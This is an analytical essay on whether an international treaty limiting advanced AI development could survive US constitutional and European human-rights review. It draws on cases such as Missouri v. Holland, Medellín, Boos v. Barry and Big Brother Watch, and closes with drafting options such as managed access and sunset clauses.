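In 1916 the United States signed a treaty with Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign relations, to protect birds that migrated across the Canadian border. Federal judges had already struck down an American law protecting such birds because they thought the power to regulate them belonged to the states. Congress passed a new law to carry out the treaty. A federal game warden named Ray Holland then caught Missouri's attorney general poaching, and Missouri challenged the law.

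In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress might have lacked the power to pass the law without the treaty. But it held that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass any law necessary and proper to carry it out. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes noted that the treaty did not contravene any "prohibitory words" in the Constitution, since Missouri relied only on the general principle that states keep the powers they have not given up. The First Amendment does contain prohibitory words ("Congress shall make no law"), so the decision doesn't help a government that wants to ban publication.

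*Holland* would help Congress against a US state that claimed only states could regulate data centres. Congress probably doesn't need the help, because it can regulate trade between states, and AI chips and cloud computing are traded nationally. That is good for supporters of an AI treaty, because *Holland* has powerful critics. In *Executing the Treaty Power*, Rosenkranz objects that it allows the president and the Senate to enlarge Congress's powers by making a treaty with a foreign government, without amending the Constitution. Defenders reply that the founders wanted the federal government to be able to keep its treaties, because the states had broken earlier ones.

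The Court had a chance to reconsider *Holland* in 2014. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had discovered that her husband was the father of her best friend's child. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and door knob at least 24 times, causing one minor burn on the friend's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

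In *Bond v. United States*, six justices avoided the constitutional question by holding that Congress had not clearly said it wanted the law to cover purely local crimes. The other three agreed that Bond should win, but the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that they would have held that the treaty power did not authorise her punishment. Congress would likewise have to say clearly that an AI statute covered a student running a banned experiment on a single graphics card. Otherwise, a judge might decide that a law against superintelligence did not apply to him.

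### Why the limits would need an act of Congress

A treaty usually changes nothing for a private company until Congress passes a law to carry it out. José Medellín was on death row in Texas when the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell him and 50 other Mexicans of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow the ruling, but Texas refused.

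In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that the International Court of Justice's ruling created an international obligation for the United States but did not bind American courts, because no treaty or statute gave it that effect. The Court also held that the president could not make the ruling binding on his own. Texas executed Medellín a few months later, in breach of the United States' obligation.

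MIRI's draft has the same problem, because it lets an international technical body change the training thresholds in an emergency. An American company could ignore the new threshold unless Congress had already given it legal force. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision that parties to the Montreal Protocol had made after the United States ratified the treaty. Congress could tell an American regulator to adopt each new threshold, but a regulator with any discretion could refuse.

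The president would also need votes in Congress to join. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*, a treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate, while a "congressional-executive agreement" goes through both houses like an ordinary law. The second route is easier, although opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 votes.

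Neither route would stop a later Congress from lifting the restrictions. A treaty and a statute have equal rank in American law, so when they conflict, judges follow the newer one. The United States would still be in breach of international law, but its companies could resume training.

### Rights that a treaty cannot override

Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at an airbase in England. Under an agreement with Britain, American military courts could try soldiers' families, and one convicted her of murder without a jury. The U.S. Supreme Court first ruled for the government, but it reheard the case and reversed itself in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with another country can give the government power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". He added that Americans could amend the Constitution if foreign commitments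 ever required more power than it allows.

Only three justices joined Black's opinion, and the two others who sided with Covert limited their opinions to death-penalty cases. But a majority of the Court adopted Black's statement in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the closest precedent for an AI research ban. A Washington, D.C., law prohibited signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they brought its government into "public odium". Three people wanted to protest within that distance, two of them outside the Soviet embassy with signs reading "RELEASE SAKHAROV" and "SOLIDARITY". The government argued that the ban was needed because a treaty obliged the United States to protect the dignity of embassies.

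The Court agreed that the country has a vital interest in keeping its international promises, but held that an interest does not become "compelling" merely because international law recognises it. It also held that the ban went too far even if this interest was compelling. Outside Washington, Congress protected diplomats with a law against threatening or harassing them, and had repealed a ban on picketing over free-speech concerns. The Court upheld another part of the Washington law, which let the police disperse a crowd outside an embassy if they reasonably believed it threatened the embassy's security or peace.

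A court could divide an AI statute in a similar way, upholding the limits on training runs and striking down the ban on papers. It would ask why controls on chips were not enough, much as the justices asked why a law against harassment was not enough. The justices left open whether international law could ever change the First Amendment analysis, so the government could argue that an AI treaty does. But the diplomatic treaty required only "appropriate steps", so Congress could choose a milder law. If an AI treaty required censorship and left no such choice, the United States would have to violate either the treaty or the Constitution.

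Governments can avoid this choice by limiting what they agree to. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to outlaw propaganda for war and incitement to hatred, much of which the First Amendment protects. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it attached a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of a treaty for the country making it. The United States' *Reservations and Declarations* state that Article 20 does not require the country to restrict speech that the Constitution protects.

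Eleven European governments objected to other American terms, especially on executing people for crimes committed as minors, but none objected to the speech reservation. Sweden complained that general appeals to national law undermine treaties. Other countries would therefore probably accept a narrow reservation about publishing more easily than a promise to obey the AI treaty only where the Constitution allows.

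However, an exception for research would do more damage than the one for hateful speech. Germany can still ban incitement at home if the United States doesn't, but nobody can keep a training method from Chinese developers once an American university has posted it online. If American negotiators insist on the research exception, the other drafters should assume the treaty will not stop publication at all.

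### The European and international test

Most countries have ratified the Covenant, and 46 European countries also belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. People in those 46 countries can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights. Both treaties protect expression (Article 19 of the Covenant and Article 10 of the Convention) and privacy (Article 17 of the Covenant and Article 8 of the Convention).

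American judges first decide which level of scrutiny a law must pass. Under the Covenant and the Convention, judges and monitors ask broadly the same questions of every restriction:

1. **Legality:** Does a public law set out the restriction clearly enough for people to follow it?
2. **Legitimate aim:** Does it serve a permitted purpose, such as national security or public safety?
3. **Necessity:** Is there a real need for it that a milder measure would not meet?
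4. **Proportionality:** Is the benefit large enough to justify the harm to the right?

Article 17 mentions only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interprets it to include the last two questions. The European Court allows governments some leeway in answering these questions. The Committee says it allows none when it judges limits on speech, though its views are not binding in the way the Court's judgments are.

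A treaty doesn't excuse European governments from these duties. In 2008 the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, annulled a measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a UN committee had linked to al-Qaeda. The EU was carrying out a Security Council decision, but Kadi had never had a fair chance to answer the evidence. In 2017 the court said the EU could not conclude an agreement on sending airline passengers' data to Canada until negotiators fixed several conflicts with fundamental rights.

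### A cap, a publication ban and mass monitoring

A company that challenged a compute cap at the European Court of Human Rights could cite *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990). The Swiss authorities had refused to let an electronics company use a satellite dish to show Soviet television at a trade fair, because the Soviet Union had not consented. They relied partly on international telecommunications rules. The Court ruled for the company, holding that freedom of expression covers the means of sending and receiving information as well as its content.

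A cap would probably still survive. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is clear, unlike a ban on AI that "could" destroy humanity. Public safety is a permitted aim, and people could keep using existing models. The company's best argument would be that the cap isn't necessary, as in an American court. The Court would probably give governments some leeway on a disputed scientific risk, especially if many countries had agreed to the same cap.

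A publication ban would be much harder to justify. The Human Rights Committee requires a government to show a "direct and immediate connection" between the speech and the threat, a test close to Justice Stewart's in the Pentagon Papers case. The Committee also says that secrecy laws should not generally cover information about scientific progress. In 1998 the European Court sided with Hans Hertel, a Swiss researcher whom judges had barred from saying that microwaved food was dangerous. The Court thought it mattered little that his opinion was a minority one.

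But Europe has no rule as strict as the American one against prior restraint. In the 1980s British judges stopped two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The European Court accepted the order for the period before the book was published in the United States, but found that it violated free expression after that, because the contents were no longer secret. A European government might therefore be able to suppress a specific, dangerous training recipe, but it would lose the case once someone published the recipe in another country.

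Limits on experiments could also face more resistance in some European countries than in the United States. Germany's constitution protects research itself, not only the publication of results. But the German Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms in 2010, partly because the organisms' effects might be irreversible. Supporters of AI limits would make the same point about superintelligence.

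The European Court of Human Rights has allowed more surveillance than many campaigners wanted. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it held that a government may intercept communications in bulk if independent officials approve the operation and it is reviewed throughout. Britain lost because a minister had approved the warrants. On the same day, the Court faulted Sweden for, among other things, having no rule that officials consider people's privacy before sharing intelligence with foreign partners. An AI treaty that let Chinese inspectors see European researchers' messages would immediately raise this problem.

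Both cases were mainly about foreign intelligence, and the Court might be stricter if a government monitored its own scientists because of their profession. In 2024 it ruled against a Russian law that would have required the messaging service Telegram to decrypt users' messages, because this would have weakened security for everyone. The EU's Court of Justice lets governments order phone companies to keep everyone's traffic records, but only for a limited time and in response to a serious threat to national security. The threat must be present or foreseeable, so lawyers would have to argue over whether superintelligence is foreseeable.

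The Covenant and the Convention also let governments suspend some rights, including speech and privacy, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The emergency must be actual or imminent, and the measures must be strictly necessary. A runaway AI system would probably qualify, but a forecast that one might exist in five years probably would not.

### The right to share in scientific progress

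A separate treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires governments to respect the freedom needed for research. A patient whose treatment depended on a banned model could argue that a halt violated this right, and a poor country could argue that the halt preserved the advantage of countries that already had the chips.

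The UN committee that monitors this covenant also supports precaution when science might cause serious and irreversible harm, even before the evidence is complete. The covenant has no rule for weighing a possible cure against a possible catastrophe. A halt would be easier to defend if it included exceptions for medicine and supervised computing for poorer countries, as MIRI's draft does, and harder if it were permanent with no way to review the evidence.

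Human rights law can also require governments to act. In 2004 the European Court held Turkey responsible for deaths at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where methane had exploded after officials ignored an expert warning. A government that knew an AI project threatened people's lives and did nothing might also violate their rights. That case involved a specific site and a well-understood gas, so it only modestly supports a duty to join a global treaty.

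### Open and closed states

The same treaty would bind the United States and China very differently. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and of scientific research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating those guarantees. The United States has ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but only signed the covenant that contains the right to science, while China has done the reverse.

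One view is that a closed state would gain from this difference. It could silence its researchers and read their messages with few legal obstacles, then exempt a secret project of its own. If each of a project's 300 staff had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be about 95 percent. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of exposure would fall to 26 percent. Newspapers in the United States would expose their own country's secret projects far more often.

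The other view is that openness is an advantage, because other countries have more reason to believe an open state's promises. A closed state would have to admit more inspectors to be equally convincing, which a government with many secrets would find hard to accept. If it refused, its rivals could keep their chips running. This argument assumes that open states are open, but the American government collected records of most Americans' phone calls for more than a decade before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

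Chinese officials might not think they were getting the better deal either. They could enforce a cap on Chinese companies, only for an American judge to strike down the same cap in the United States, where companies have far more computing power. They would see independent courts as another way for the United States to break its commitments.

Which states gain from a treaty probably depends on what it limits. Restrictions on research favor closed states, because outsiders can hardly see what their scientists are doing. Limits on chips favor them less, because foreign inspectors can count chips. American courts are also less likely to strike down limits on chips, so a treaty based on hardware would bind open and closed states more equally.

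### What drafters could do

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each country to carry it out "in accordance with its constitutional processes". This lets a federal country decide who enforces the rules, but it doesn't excuse a country whose courts later strike them down. Drafters could go further and require of each country only what its constitution allows, but a government that wanted an exemption could then rewrite its constitution to get one.

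The same convention handles inspections better, through a procedure called managed access. During a challenge inspection, a country must allow as much access as it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. It may also log off its computers before inspectors enter. This works in a chemical plant, but inspectors at a data centre would need to examine the computers themselves. An AI treaty would therefore need different substitutes for full access, such as re-running part of the training on site.

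Sunset dates, on which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, make restrictions easier to defend in court because a temporary burden is smaller and renewal requires another look at the evidence. But, like Finke's five-year term, they also give a government that wants to race a convenient time to leave the agreement. Drafters could keep the cap in force indefinitely and require renewal every year or two only for the most intrusive domestic powers, such as access to researchers' messages.

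Judicial review protects people from mistakes, and a treaty without it would be vulnerable in European courts from the start. After courts began to side with people in Kadi's position, the UN appointed an ombudsperson to hear requests for removal from the al-Qaeda sanctions list. An AI agency that named banned researchers or companies would need something similar. But a clause requiring review by national courts would restrain the United States much more than China, whose judges answer to the Communist Party. An international panel could review decisions in both countries, though it could not force a government to obey.

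Negotiators could also find out what courts will accept before the treaty takes effect. The EU can ask its Court of Justice in advance, as it did with the Canadian agreement. American federal courts do not give advisory opinions, so Congress would have to pass the law first and wait for someone to sue. Even a fast court case is slow compared with AI development. The TikTok case took just under nine months to go from statute to Supreme Court decision.

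No test will settle every case, so the treaty should specify what happens if a court blocks part of it. It could require the affected country to notify the other members and propose a substitute measure. For example, if American courts protected the publication of a paper that made training five times as efficient, members could lower a training cap of 10^24 FLOP to 2 × 10^23. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent utilization could reach the lower cap in about a year, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters.
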